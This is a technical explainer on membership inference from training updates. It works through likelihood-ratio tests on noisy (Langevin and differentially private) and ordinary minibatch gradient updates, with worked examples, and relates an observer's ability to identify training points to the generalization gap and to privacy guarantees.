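# Identifying training samples from noisy gradient updates, and what this says about the generalization gap

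## Background: updates, the generalization gap and statistical tests

A machine learning model uses a long list of numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. Training starts from arbitrary parameter values and changes them a little at a time, computing each change, or update, from examples in the training data. The updates therefore contain information about those examples. Given the updates from a training run, can someone tell which data points were used to compute them, and what does the answer imply about the model's performance on new data?

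How well the best statistical test can tell training points from fresh ones sets an upper bound on the average difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. If even that test can hardly tell them apart, the model must on average do about as well on new data as on its training data. The converse is false, because a model can do equally well on both and still leave its training points easy to identify.

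Deciding whether a given point was in a model's training data is called membership inference, and it can reveal private information. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with one particular disease. Anyone who can show that a certain person's record was in the training data has learned that person's diagnosis. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed that a large difference between performance on training data and on fresh data is enough to make membership inference possible, but that membership inference is also possible without such a difference. Good performance on new data therefore does not show that the training data are private.

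### Loss, gradient and update

A loss function scores a model's prediction on a data point, with higher scores for worse predictions. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. It gives little guidance during training because a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change the number of errors. Developers therefore train on a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, which falls gradually as the model assigns more probability to the correct label, and use the number of errors to evaluate the result.

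The gradient of the loss at a data point is a list of $D$ numbers, one for each parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Write $w_t$ for the parameters after $t$ updates, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training points and $\ell(w,z)$ for the loss at point $z$. A full-batch update averages the gradients at all $n$ points and steps against the average:

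$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far the parameters move in each update. With millions of training points, a full pass through the data for every update would take too much computation, so ordinary training averages the gradient over a minibatch of $b$ random points instead. This minibatch gradient is a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and the noise shrinks as $b$ grows. Training stops after $T$ updates. The trajectory is the sequence $w_0,\dots,w_T$, and the finished model is $w_T$.

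A simple example shows how an update can reveal training data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) uses a model with a single parameter $w$, numerical data points $y$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$. The gradient at $y$ is $w-y$, so every update moves $w$ towards the data. Suppose an observer knows that three of the four training points are 1, 2 and 5, and that the fourth is either 4 or 8. Training starts at $w=0$ with step size 0.1. If the fourth point is 4, the average gradient is −3 and $w$ moves to 0.3. If it is 8, the average gradient is −4 and $w$ moves to 0.4. The observer can therefore identify the fourth point from the new value of $w$.

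The Langevin update, which takes its name from a physical model of particles jostled by heat, makes this harder by adding Gaussian noise at each step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh list of $D$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so a larger $\beta$ means weaker noise. In the toy case with $\beta=20$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which equals the distance between the two possible destinations. An observer who sees $w$ land on 0.38 therefore has only weak evidence for 8 over 4. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information and an Application*, based their analysis on this update, partly because its noise has a known distribution, which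 makes an exact test possible. Ordinary training adds no such noise, although the random choice of batch also creates uncertainty. Training under differential privacy (a guarantee that swapping one training point barely changes the probability of any result) typically adds noise on purpose.

### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the expected loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training data:

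$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\ell(w_T,z)] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w_T,z_i)$$

Fresh data means new points from the same distribution as the training points. A model applied to a different population may fail for reasons the gap does not cover. The loss in this formula is the one used to evaluate the trained model, usually the 0–1 loss. Suppose a classifier mislabels 3 of its 100 training images and would mislabel 11% of fresh images. Its training loss is 0.03, its expected loss on fresh data is 0.11, and the gap is 0.08.

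The loss on fresh data is the training loss plus the generalization gap, so when the gap is small, the training loss is a good estimate of the loss on fresh data. A small gap doesn't mean the model is good. A program that guesses at random among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time on both training images and new ones, so its gap is zero.

Measured generalization gaps vary widely. Haghifam and colleagues trained small networks with the Langevin update. One had a training error of 4.33% on handwritten digits and a gap of 0.88 percentage points. Another had a training error of 9.39% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a gap of 32.89 points. Hardt and Recht describe a network with about 1.6 million parameters that labels all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly and 85.75% of fresh ones, a gap of about 14 points. When the training images are given random labels, the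 same kind of network still reaches zero training loss, but its error on fresh images rises to 90%. So neither the architecture nor the training loss determines the gap. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund instead start from how strongly the learned parameters depend on the particular points in the training set. An observer who wants to identify those points exploits the same dependence.

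The generalization gap of a single run depends on which training data were drawn and on the randomness of training, so nearly all the results below bound the gap's expectation over both.

### Testing which point was in the training data

A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two explanations of an observation. For membership, the explanations are that a point was in the training data or that it was not. Yeom and colleagues frame this as a game. A fair coin decides whether a point comes from the training set or fresh from the same distribution, and the test must determine which, given the point and access to the model. The true positive rate is the share of training points that the test flags as training points, and the false positive rate is the share of fresh points that it wrongly flags. The advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A test that flags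 60% of training points and 25% of fresh ones has an advantage of 0.35 and is right 67.5% of the time in the game. In general, the advantage is twice the probability of being right, minus one, so random guessing has advantage 0 and a perfect test has advantage 1.

Many of the proofs use a variant of this game with a candidate pair of points from the same distribution. A hidden bit, set by a fair coin toss, decides which of the two goes into the training data, and the other serves as the fresh point. The points alone don't reveal which was chosen, so any advantage must come from the updates or the model. In the toy case above, the numbers 4 and 8 are such a pair.

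Advantage is the difference between the rates at which a test flags training points and fresh points, so two tests with the same advantage can differ in how reliable their flags are. A test that flags 50% of training points and 40% of fresh ones has an advantage of 0.1, as does a test that flags 10% of training points and no fresh ones. Every point the second test flags is a training point, while a flag from the first is only weak evidence.

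Suppose someone picks one of two coins, one fair and one bent so that it lands heads three times in four, and tosses it ten times. A test must determine from the tosses whether it was the bent coin. The natural measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed tosses are with the bent coin than with the fair one. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each tail halves it. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the ratio because it turns multiplication into addition. A head adds 0.41 to the log-likelihood ratio and a tail subtracts 0.69. Evidence from a long series of observations, such as updates, can then be added up one observation at a time.

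Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test beats a threshold on this ratio. Fix the false positive rate you are willing to tolerate; among all tests that respect it, the one with the highest true positive rate flags exactly those observations whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off. The reasoning resembles shopping on a budget. Putting an outcome on the "flag" list costs its probability under the fair coin and buys its probability under the bent one, so the sensible shopper takes the outcomes with the best ratio first and stops when the budget runs out. (If the budget runs out partway through an outcome, the best test flags that outcome only some of the time.)

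With ten tosses, flagging eight or more heads gives a false positive rate of 5.5% and a true positive rate of 52.6%. Flagging the coin whenever the last three tosses are all heads is worse on both measures, with a false positive rate of 12.5% and a true positive rate of 42.2%. Flagging whenever the log-likelihood ratio is above zero, which here means seven or more heads, gives a true positive rate of 77.6% and a false positive rate of 17.2%. The difference, an advantage of 0.60, is the largest any rule can achieve with ten tosses. The lemma assumes that the tester can compute both probabilities, which is possible for updates with Gaussian noise.

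### Two measures of information

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the average log-likelihood ratio when the observations really come from $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide. For the bent coin against the fair one, it is 0.13 per toss and 1.31 for ten tosses. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of a loaded die that only lands on even numbers. Its divergence from a fair die is $\log 2$, but the divergence of the fair die from the loaded one is infinite, because a single odd roll rules out the loaded die. Later bounds rely on two properties. By the chain rule, the divergence between two sequences is the sum of the average divergences at each step given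 the steps before, which lets one analyse a training run update by update. By Pinsker's inequality, no test between $P$ and $Q$ has an advantage above $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$. For the ten tosses this bound is 0.81, while the best test's advantage is 0.60.

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are independent. A hidden bit from a fair coin toss has $\log 2\approx0.69$ units of uncertainty, so the mutual information between that bit and an observation lies between 0 (the observation reveals nothing about the bit) and 0.69 (the observation determines the bit). With $n$ candidate pairs there are $n$ hidden bits, one for each training point. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the amount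 an observation reveals about all these bits to someone who already knows every pair, and it is at most $n\log 2$. The mutual information between the parameters and the training data has no such bound and can be infinite even for algorithms that provably generalize. Haghifam and colleagues proved that the CMI of the finished model is never larger than this mutual information.

### Three observers

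The quality of the best test depends on what the tester can see. One observer sees the whole trajectory of updates. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) point out in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* that usually only the developer can do this. Anyone who follows a series of published versions of a model sees part of the trajectory. Another observer, such as a user who downloads the model's parameters, sees only the finished model. The weakest observer, such as a customer who queries a company's server and gets back predictions or losses, sees only the model's outputs.

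These observers are strictly ordered by how much they know. The finished model is the last entry of the trajectory, and its outputs follow from its parameters and the queries. By the data processing inequality, processing an observation cannot add information about what produced it. The best advantage from seeing the updates is therefore at least as large as from seeing the finished model, which is at least as large as from seeing only its outputs.

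Someone who sees only a final statistic can miss much of the evidence that a particular point was in the data. Suppose a company collects data in equal batches and after each batch publishes the average of everything so far. Two consecutive averages reveal the average of the newest batch, so an observer who has both only needs to detect a point among that batch's members. Someone who sees just the final average has to detect the same point among all the data ever collected. Michel and colleagues derived the best test for this case with Gaussian data. For an observer who sees the whole sequence and knows which batch to examine, the test's power does not depend on how many batches came before or after, whereas the evidence in the final average weakens as data accumulate.

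In the theory, the tester also knows the training procedure and, in the candidate-pair game, both members of every pair, which a real attacker may not know. The tester gets this information because bounding the gap requires a limit on the best possible test. A weak attack's failure proves nothing about the gap, since a better attack might succeed. The tester likewise sees the updates, although the gap depends only on the finished model. The updates reveal at least as much as the finished model does, so a bound based on them is still valid, but it may be far too high.

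## Testing updates that contain added noise

Haghifam and colleagues built their test for the observer who sees the whole trajectory. They play the candidate-pair game for one randomly chosen place in the training set, with candidates A and B. The observer knows both candidates, the other $n-1$ training points, the step size and the strength of the noise. Only the individual noise draws and the coin toss that decided between A and B are hidden, and the observer has to guess the coin toss.

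Hardly any real attacker knows this much. According to *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit $\epsilon$ in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Keller and colleagues, 2021), the closest case is federated learning, in which several data owners train one model together. Each owner computes gradients on its own records, and a central server combines them and sends the result to everyone, so every participant sees every joint update but not the other participants' records. Bernau and colleagues proved, for a closely related game, that a limit on a better-informed observer's success also applies to observers who know less, since the better-informed observer can ignore the extra knowledge and run the same test.

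### The evidence in one update

Suppose the parameters have just moved from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. The observer can compute the gradients of all $n-1$ known points at $w_t$ and take their contribution out of the movement, which leaves the remainder

$$r_t = w_{t+1} - w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{known } i}\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)$$

By the Langevin formula, this remainder equals $-\tfrac{\eta}{n}$ times the gradient at the hidden training point, plus Gaussian noise. The gradients at the two candidates are $g_A$ and $g_B$, and their difference is $\zeta = g_A - g_B$.

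This subtraction removes most of a typical update. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) predicted the missing point's gradient by averaging the gradients of the points they knew, without using candidates or running a test. In their experiments, the sum of the squared prediction errors was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the sum of the squared gradient lengths.

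If the developer trained on A, the remainder comes from a Gaussian cloud with its centre at $-\eta g_A/n$. If the developer trained on B, the centre is $-\eta g_B/n$. Both clouds have the same spread, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$ in every direction. The centres lie $\eta\|\zeta\|/n$ apart, and dividing this distance by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the update:

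$$s = \frac{\eta\|\zeta\|/n}{\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}} = \frac{\|\zeta\|}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\eta\beta}{2}}$$

For two Gaussians with equal spread, the log-likelihood ratio compares squared distances to the two centres. In favour of A it is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\beta}{4\eta}\left(\left\|r_t+\tfrac{\eta}{n}g_B\right\|^2 - \left\|r_t+\tfrac{\eta}{n}g_A\right\|^2\right)$$

which is positive when the remainder lies nearer to A's centre. At even odds, then, the best rule is to guess the nearer centre.

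To find how often this rule fails, draw a line through the two centres. Noise at right angles to the line changes both distances equally and cancels in $\lambda_t$. Only noise along the line matters, and the guess is wrong when that noise carries the remainder past the midpoint, which lies $s/2$ standard deviations from either centre. With $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$,

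$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \Phi(-s/2), \qquad \text{advantage} = 2\,\Phi(s/2)-1$$

Bernau and colleagues arrived at the same formula for the advantage, which does not include the number of parameters $D$. With a million parameters, the noise vector is about a thousand standard deviations long, while the shift caused by swapping the candidates may be a tenth of one standard deviation. But the observer knows both candidates, and therefore knows the direction of the shift and can ignore the noise in every other direction.

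In the one-parameter example from the background, the fourth data point was either 4 or 8, with $n=4$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=20$. The gradients at 4 and 8 always differ by 4, so $s=1$ and the best guess after one update is wrong 31% of the time. If the update gives $w=0.38$, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of 8 is 0.3, so an observer who started at even odds should give 8 a probability of 57%.

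### Adding up evidence over many updates

After $T$ updates the observer has $T$ remainders, and they depend on one another. The gradients in each update depend on $w_t$, and $w_t$ depends on all the earlier noise and on the hidden point itself. The likelihood nevertheless splits into one factor per update. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of $w_1$ given $w_0$, times the probability of $w_2$ given $w_1$, and so on, and because each update uses fresh noise, every factor is the Gaussian just described:

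$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid w_0, A) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(w_{t+1}\mid w_t, A)$$

At each update, the observer computes both candidates' gradients at the parameters $w_t$ that training actually reached and compares how well each candidate explains the next step. The observer doesn't need to work out where training would have gone with the other candidate, which would require a second run and a guess at its noise. Taking logarithms turns the product into a running sum, $\Lambda_T=\lambda_0+\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{T-1}$.

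Given the past, each term $\lambda_t$ is normally distributed with variance $s_t^2$ and mean $s_t^2/2$ if the developer trained on A, or $-s_t^2/2$ if on B. When the ratios $s_t$ do not vary from run to run, the sum is also normal, with variance $S^2=s_0^2+\dots+s_{T-1}^2$ and mean $S^2/2$ or $-S^2/2$. The observer then faces the same problem as with a single update of strength $S$, and the best error is $\Phi(-S/2)$. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) give the same rule for combining strengths in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* and trace it to the symmetry of Gaussian noise, which looks the same from every direction, so many small shifts along separate axes are as easy to detect as a single shift of length $S$ along their diagonal.

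Putting in the formula for $s$, with constant $\beta$,

$$S^2 = \frac{\beta}{2n^2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\|\zeta_t\|^2$$

So smaller steps do not hide the training point if the developer takes proportionally more of them. Halving $\eta$ makes each update less informative, but doubling the number of updates restores $S$ to its original value, as long as the gradient differences stay about the same.

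In real training the ratios vary from run to run, because $\zeta_t$ depends on the parameters, which the noise changes. Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, showed that the rule still gives a lower bound on the error. If $S^2$ is always at most $S_0^2$ during training, then the test on the trajectory is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean $S_0$, both with variance 1. The error therefore cannot fall below $\Phi(-S_0/2)$.

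Their proof builds a whole sequence of observations from that single draw. Each observation is a multiple of the draw plus extra noise, which exactly cancels the correlation caused by reusing the draw. The construction needs only the signal strengths so far, so it works even when later strengths depend on earlier observations. If someone could beat the limit on the full sequence, they could build the sequence from a single draw and beat the limit on that draw, which is impossible. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved the same rule independently by tracking the running log-likelihood ratio and building from it a quantity that cannot rise on average.

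An average value of $S^2$ cannot replace the cap, because it can understate the observer's error. Suppose $S^2$ is 0 in half of all runs and 8 in the other half. The average is 4, which would suggest an error of 16%. But the observer guesses blindly when $S^2$ is 0, erring 50% of the time, and errs 8% of the time when it is 8, so the overall error is 29%.

### From evidence to a degree of belief

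Haghifam and colleagues keep a separate score for each candidate, the sum of the squared misfits so far:

$$Y_{t,A} = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\frac{\beta_i}{4\eta_i}\left\|r_i+\tfrac{\eta_i}{n}\,g_{A,i}\right\|^2$$

and likewise $Y_{t,B}$, where $g_{A,i}$ is A's gradient at $w_i$. A low score means that the candidate explains the movements well. Their test statistic, $Y_{t,B}-Y_{t,A}$, is exactly the running sum $\Lambda_t$. Since the coin is fair, it is also the logarithm of the odds that A was in the training data, and Bayes' rule turns it into a probability:

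$$\Pr(A\mid w_0,\dots,w_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Lambda_t}}$$

The observer can compute this belief after every update, starting each time from the belief after the previous one. Bernau and colleagues use the belief, updated in this way, to score how identifiable a record is.

Haghifam and colleagues also allow other conversions, using any function $\theta$ that turns the statistic into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainty that the sample was A. A sensible choice gives $\tfrac12$ at zero evidence, treats the two candidates alike, and approaches 0 or 1 as the evidence grows. Their examples are $\tfrac12(1+\tanh x)$, $\tfrac12(1+\operatorname{erf}x)$, where erf is an S-shaped curve closely related to $\Phi$, and a step function that gives 0 or 1 for any nonzero evidence.

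All of these functions give more extreme beliefs than Bayes' rule. For a log-likelihood ratio of 1, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 73%, the tanh function 88%, the erf function 92% and the hard switch 100%. The tanh version in effect counts the evidence twice, and replacing $x$ by $x/2$ would turn it into Bayes' rule. Haghifam and colleagues could leave the choice open because they use the belief to predict the next update in a bound on the generalization gap, and the bound holds for every $\theta$. Bayes' rule is the right choice when the belief itself needs to be an accurate probability.

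### A worked example

Suppose there are $n=1000$ training points, the step size is $\eta=0.01$, the inverse temperature is $\beta=5000$, and the two candidates' gradients differ by a vector of length 20 that stays constant throughout training. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times0.01/5000}=0.002$ in each direction. Swapping the candidates shifts the update by $0.01\times20/1000=0.0002$. The ratio of shift to noise is therefore $s=0.1$, so a single update gives almost no evidence about which candidate was used. The true positive rates below are for an observer who wrongly flags A in at most 1% of runs trained on B.

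| Updates | $S$ | Log-likelihood ratio if A was in the data (mean ± standard deviation) | Error at even odds | Advantage | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 ± 0.1 | 48% | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 ± 1 | 31% | 0.38 | 9% |
| 400 | 2 | 2 ± 2 | 16% | 0.68 | 37% |
| 1600 | 4 | 8 ± 4 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 95% |

The mean of the accumulated evidence grows in proportion to the number of updates, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After one update, the standard deviation is twenty times the mean. The two are equal after 400 updates, and after 1600 the mean is twice the standard deviation. Individual updates are no easier to read, but the evidence accumulates because each update has fresh noise while the hidden point stays the same.

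The error at even odds also hides how rarely the observer can be confident. After 100 updates the observer guesses right 69% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the test catches only 9% of training points.

On Dong and colleagues' rough scale, a strength of 0.5 is reasonably private and 1 is borderline. At 3 there is basically no privacy, since an attacker can keep both kinds of error to 7%, and at 6 both can be as low as 0.1%. In the example, training reaches strengths of 0.5, 1, 3 and 6 after 25, 100, 900 and 3600 updates.

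With ten times as much training data, the observer would need a hundred times as many updates. If $n=10{,}000$ and everything else stays the same, $s$ falls to 0.01, and the observer needs 160,000 updates to reach an error of 2.3%. A developer with more data usually trains for more updates, so in practice the extra data gives less protection than the formula for one update suggests.

### When gradient differences change

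$\|\zeta\|$ need not stay constant during training. It does in the one-parameter example, where the error falls to 2.3% after 16 updates and continues to fall.

With the logistic loss, gradients shrink as the model learns. For a linear classifier, the gradient at a point with features $x$ has length $(1-p)\|x\|$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks fifty-fold. Once the model classifies both candidates confidently, the gradient difference is close to zero and further updates add almost no evidence. If $\|\zeta\|$ in the worked example starts at 20 and halves every 100 updates, $S^2$ never exceeds 0.73, and the error stays above 33% however long training continues.

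Fitting the training point, though, doesn't by itself stop the observer from gaining evidence. Suppose candidates A and B both have features of length 20, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on A, its training point, and 0.3 on B, which it has never seen. A's gradient has length 0.2 and B's has length 14, so the difference is still about 14. Each new update lacks the large contribution B would have made, which is evidence for A. The observer therefore keeps gaining evidence for as long as the model does well on the training point and badly on the fresh one, as happens when the generalization gap is large. In the experiments of Haghifam and colleagues, the test's error became vanishingly small after about 600 updates on CIFAR-10, where the gap was 33 percentage points. On handwritten digits, with a convolutional network and a gap of about half a point, the test did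 only slightly better than guessing.

Developers also change the noise and the step size during training, so the same gradient difference can give more evidence at some updates than at others. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the step size falls from 0.06 to 0.024 while the noise falls seventeen-fold. Relative to the noise, a gradient difference of a given length therefore shifts the last updates nearly seven times as much as the first.

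A large difference early in training has a lasting effect. If $\|\zeta\|$ is 600 in a single update of the worked example, then $s=3$ for that update, and the observer's error drops to 6.7%. Another hundred ordinary updates reduce the error only to 5.7%, because the observer already mostly knows the answer. The same hundred updates would have reduced an undecided observer's error from 50% to 31%.

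All the updates together can give at most 0.69 nats of information about the hidden bit, because that is all the bit contains. To an observer with no idea which candidate was used, an update with $s=0.1$ gives about $s^2/8=0.00125$ nats. Adding this up over 1600 updates gives 2 nats, which exceeds the limit because the sum counts the same information several times. The bound of Haghifam and colleagues avoids much of this double counting because their prediction of each update uses the belief formed from the earlier ones.

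### An observer who does not know the other points

So far, the observer could subtract the exact gradients of all the other training points. An observer who knows only the data distribution can subtract only the expected gradient, so the unknown points add further noise.

Suppose the model in the worked example has 200 parameters, and each coordinate of a data point's gradient varies independently from point to point with a standard deviation of 1. Two random gradients then differ by about $\sqrt{2\times200}=20$, as before. Not knowing the other 999 points adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 along the line between the two centres. This is small compared with the deliberate noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.002, so the error on a single update stays at 48%.

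Over 1600 updates, it matters a great deal whether the observer knows the other training points. The deliberate noise is fresh each time and averages out, but the other points are the same in every update. If their gradients also stay the same, so does the observer's mistake about them, and more updates would hardly help. After 1600 updates, the error is about 38% for an observer who doesn't know the other points, against 2.3% for one who does. Fixed gradients are a pessimistic case for the observer, because when the gradients change during training, the mistake changes too and partly averages out.

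Under these assumptions the strength $S$ can never exceed about $\sqrt{2D/n}$, which here is 0.63. The number of parameters matters for this observer, though it did not for the fully informed one. More parameters give a point's gradient more directions in which to differ from the others, and more points make any one gradient harder to pick out. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) analyses one noisy update more fully, for an attacker who must decide whether a given gradient was part of the average, and also finds that the attacker's success depends largely on the ratio of parameters to averaged points. For a network with 1.6 million parameters and 50,000 training points, the formula would give a limit of 8, which is too high to offer useful protection. That figure is only indicative, because real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, but it suggests that an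 observer's ignorance of the other data is a weak defence when a model has many more parameters than training points.

The same analysis shows that atypical gradients are easier to detect, and that without some restriction on the gradients, there may always be one extreme enough to be detected by how much it shifts the average. Private training therefore caps the length of each gradient.

An observer may also not know when the point was used. In the worked example it contributes to every update, but many developers shuffle the data and use each point in one batch per pass. Negrea and colleagues noted that leaving out the point then has no effect on most of the individual updates. The observer has to look for one shifted update among $M$. The largest of $M$ standard normal draws seldom exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so the shift stands out once it is larger than that. Ertan and van Dijk (2026),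 in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, used this idea to derive a lower limit on the noise that private training needs. For one pass of 1000 updates, if the noise has a standard deviation below 0.27 times the largest allowed gradient, an observer who can subtract everything else achieves an advantage of at least 0.45 against the most exposed record. With noise at 0.27 times that gradient, an observer who also knew which update to examine would have an advantage of 0.94, so shuffling helps, but it can't make up for weak noise.

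### Two candidates, or present and absent

A real attacker usually wants to know whether a particular record was in the data, and rarely has two candidates with a guarantee that one of them was. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, but the size of the signal depends on what "absent" means.

In the usual definition for private training, an absent record contributes a gradient of zero to the sum. If the developer still divides by the same number, the two centres differ by $\eta g/n$, where $g$ is the record's own gradient, and $\|g\|$ replaces $\|\zeta\|$ in the formula for $s$. If the developer divides by the number of records present, removing a record also gives slightly more weight to the others, so the centres differ by $\eta(g-\bar g)/n$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the other points. Only the difference between the record's gradient and this average can then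 reveal the record's presence. Negrea and colleagues measured the same difference as the error of their predictions.

Late in training, the average gradient is often close to zero, which makes the three kinds of difference easy to compare. Two unrelated gradients of length 14 lie about 20 apart, so $s$ is $\sqrt2$ times larger when choosing between two candidates than when deciding whether one record was present, and the choice is easier. In the worked example, the error after 400 updates is 16% for choosing between two candidates and 24% for deciding whether one record was present. Early in training, a record's presence can be easier to detect than its identity if the divisor is fixed, because when nearly all gradients point the same way, the shared part cancels in $g_A-g_B$ but not in $g$.

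If no gradient can be longer than $C$, removing a record changes the sum of gradients by at most $C$, while replacing it can change the sum by up to $2C$ if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. Bernau and colleagues point out that definitions of differential privacy use both versions, so a reported guarantee is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers removing a record or replacing one.

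The two-candidate game also starts at even odds by construction, whereas an attacker who wonders whether a named person was among a hospital's patients may start at a probability of one in a hundred. The log-likelihood ratio must then exceed 4.6 before the person is more likely to be present than absent. With $S=2$, the strength reached after 400 updates in the worked example, only about 10% of the people in the data would produce a ratio that high. With $S=4$, about 80% would.

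## Testing the updates of ordinary minibatch training

Ordinary training adds no noise to its updates, so an observer who sees $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ and knows the step size can compute the batch's average gradient exactly, as $m=(w_t-w_{t+1})/\eta$. If the observer also knows every other point in the batch, they can compute the remaining point's gradient exactly, so the test fails only if both candidates have the same gradient.

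The gradients of the other points in the batch act as noise to an observer who doesn't know those points. In this section, the observer knows the population the data come from, sees the update, and has to decide whether one target point was in the batch or another random point took its place.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and gradients in the population have mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The average of 100 random gradients then has a standard deviation of 1. A target with gradient 20 moves that average by $20/100=0.2$ when it is in the batch, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $s=0.2$. If the target is equally likely to be in the batch or not, the best guess of whether it was included is right 54% of the time. Increasing the batch size to 400 would divide the shift by four but the noise only by two, so $s$ would fall to 0.1.

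### The best test for a batch average

Real models have many parameters, and their gradients need not follow any standard distribution. By the central limit theorem, though, the average of many independent draws is approximately normal whatever the distribution of a single draw. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci use this to derive a test. Write $g$ for the target's gradient at the current parameters, $\mu$ for the population's mean gradient and $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix, which records how much the gradient varies in each parameter and how these variations go together. The batch average is then approximately

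$$m\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\ \tfrac1b\Sigma\right)\ \text{(absent)},\qquad m\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu+\tfrac1b(g-\mu),\ \tfrac{b-1}{b^2}\Sigma\right)\ \text{(present)}$$

If the target is in the batch, the centre moves a fraction $1/b$ of the way from $\mu$ to $g$. The spread also shrinks slightly, because only $b-1$ of the points are still random. The Neyman–Pearson lemma says to compute the likelihood ratio of these two distributions, and its logarithm simplifies to

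$$\Lambda=\frac D2\ln\frac{b}{b-1}+\frac K2-\frac{b}{2(b-1)}\,(m-g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(m-g),\qquad K=(g-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(g-\mu)$$

Only the last term of $\Lambda$ depends on the update, so the test measures the distance between the batch average and the target's gradient, and flags the target if that distance is small enough.

The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures that distance in units of natural variation. Suppose gradients vary independently in two parameters, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A target that deviates from the mean by 10 in the first parameter and 3 in the second is one standard deviation out in the first and three in the second. Its $K$ is $1+9=10$, and nine tenths of the evidence comes from the second parameter, where the absolute deviation is smaller.

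$K$ measures how atypical the target's gradient is, and Leemann and colleagues call it the gradient susceptibility. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) studies the best attack on one fixed data point given a published average, and finds that the attack's advantage depends on the same distance between the point and the population. The proof uses an Edgeworth expansion, which adds the leading corrections to the normal approximation. Michel and colleagues derived the same likelihood ratio for training updates, also by treating batch gradients as Gaussian. They note that a poor Gaussian fit weakens the test but does not invalidate a privacy audit based on it, because the audit counts the test's actual errors.

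### How strong the test is

In units of natural variation, the target shifts the batch average by $\sqrt K/b$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt b$ in every direction. The ratio is $\sqrt{K/b}$. The average of $K$ over the population is exactly $D$, the number of parameters, so for a typical point

$$s\approx\sqrt{D/b}$$

This is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ than the limit for two candidates in the previous section. Leemann and colleagues give a fuller formula for large $D$ and $b$, which also counts the evidence from the reduced spread:

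$$s=\frac{D+(2b-1)K}{b\sqrt{2D+4bK}}$$

The reduced spread contributes very little. With $D=b=650$, a target whose gradient equals the population mean has $K=0$ and $s=0.03$.

| Parameters $D$ | Batch size $b$ | Atypicality $K$ | $s$ | Advantage | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 650 | 650 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 650 | 6500 | 650 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 650 | 6500 | 6500 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 9% |

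A point ten times as atypical as average is as easy to identify in a batch of 6500 as an average point is in a batch of 650, so a large batch protects typical points much better than outliers.

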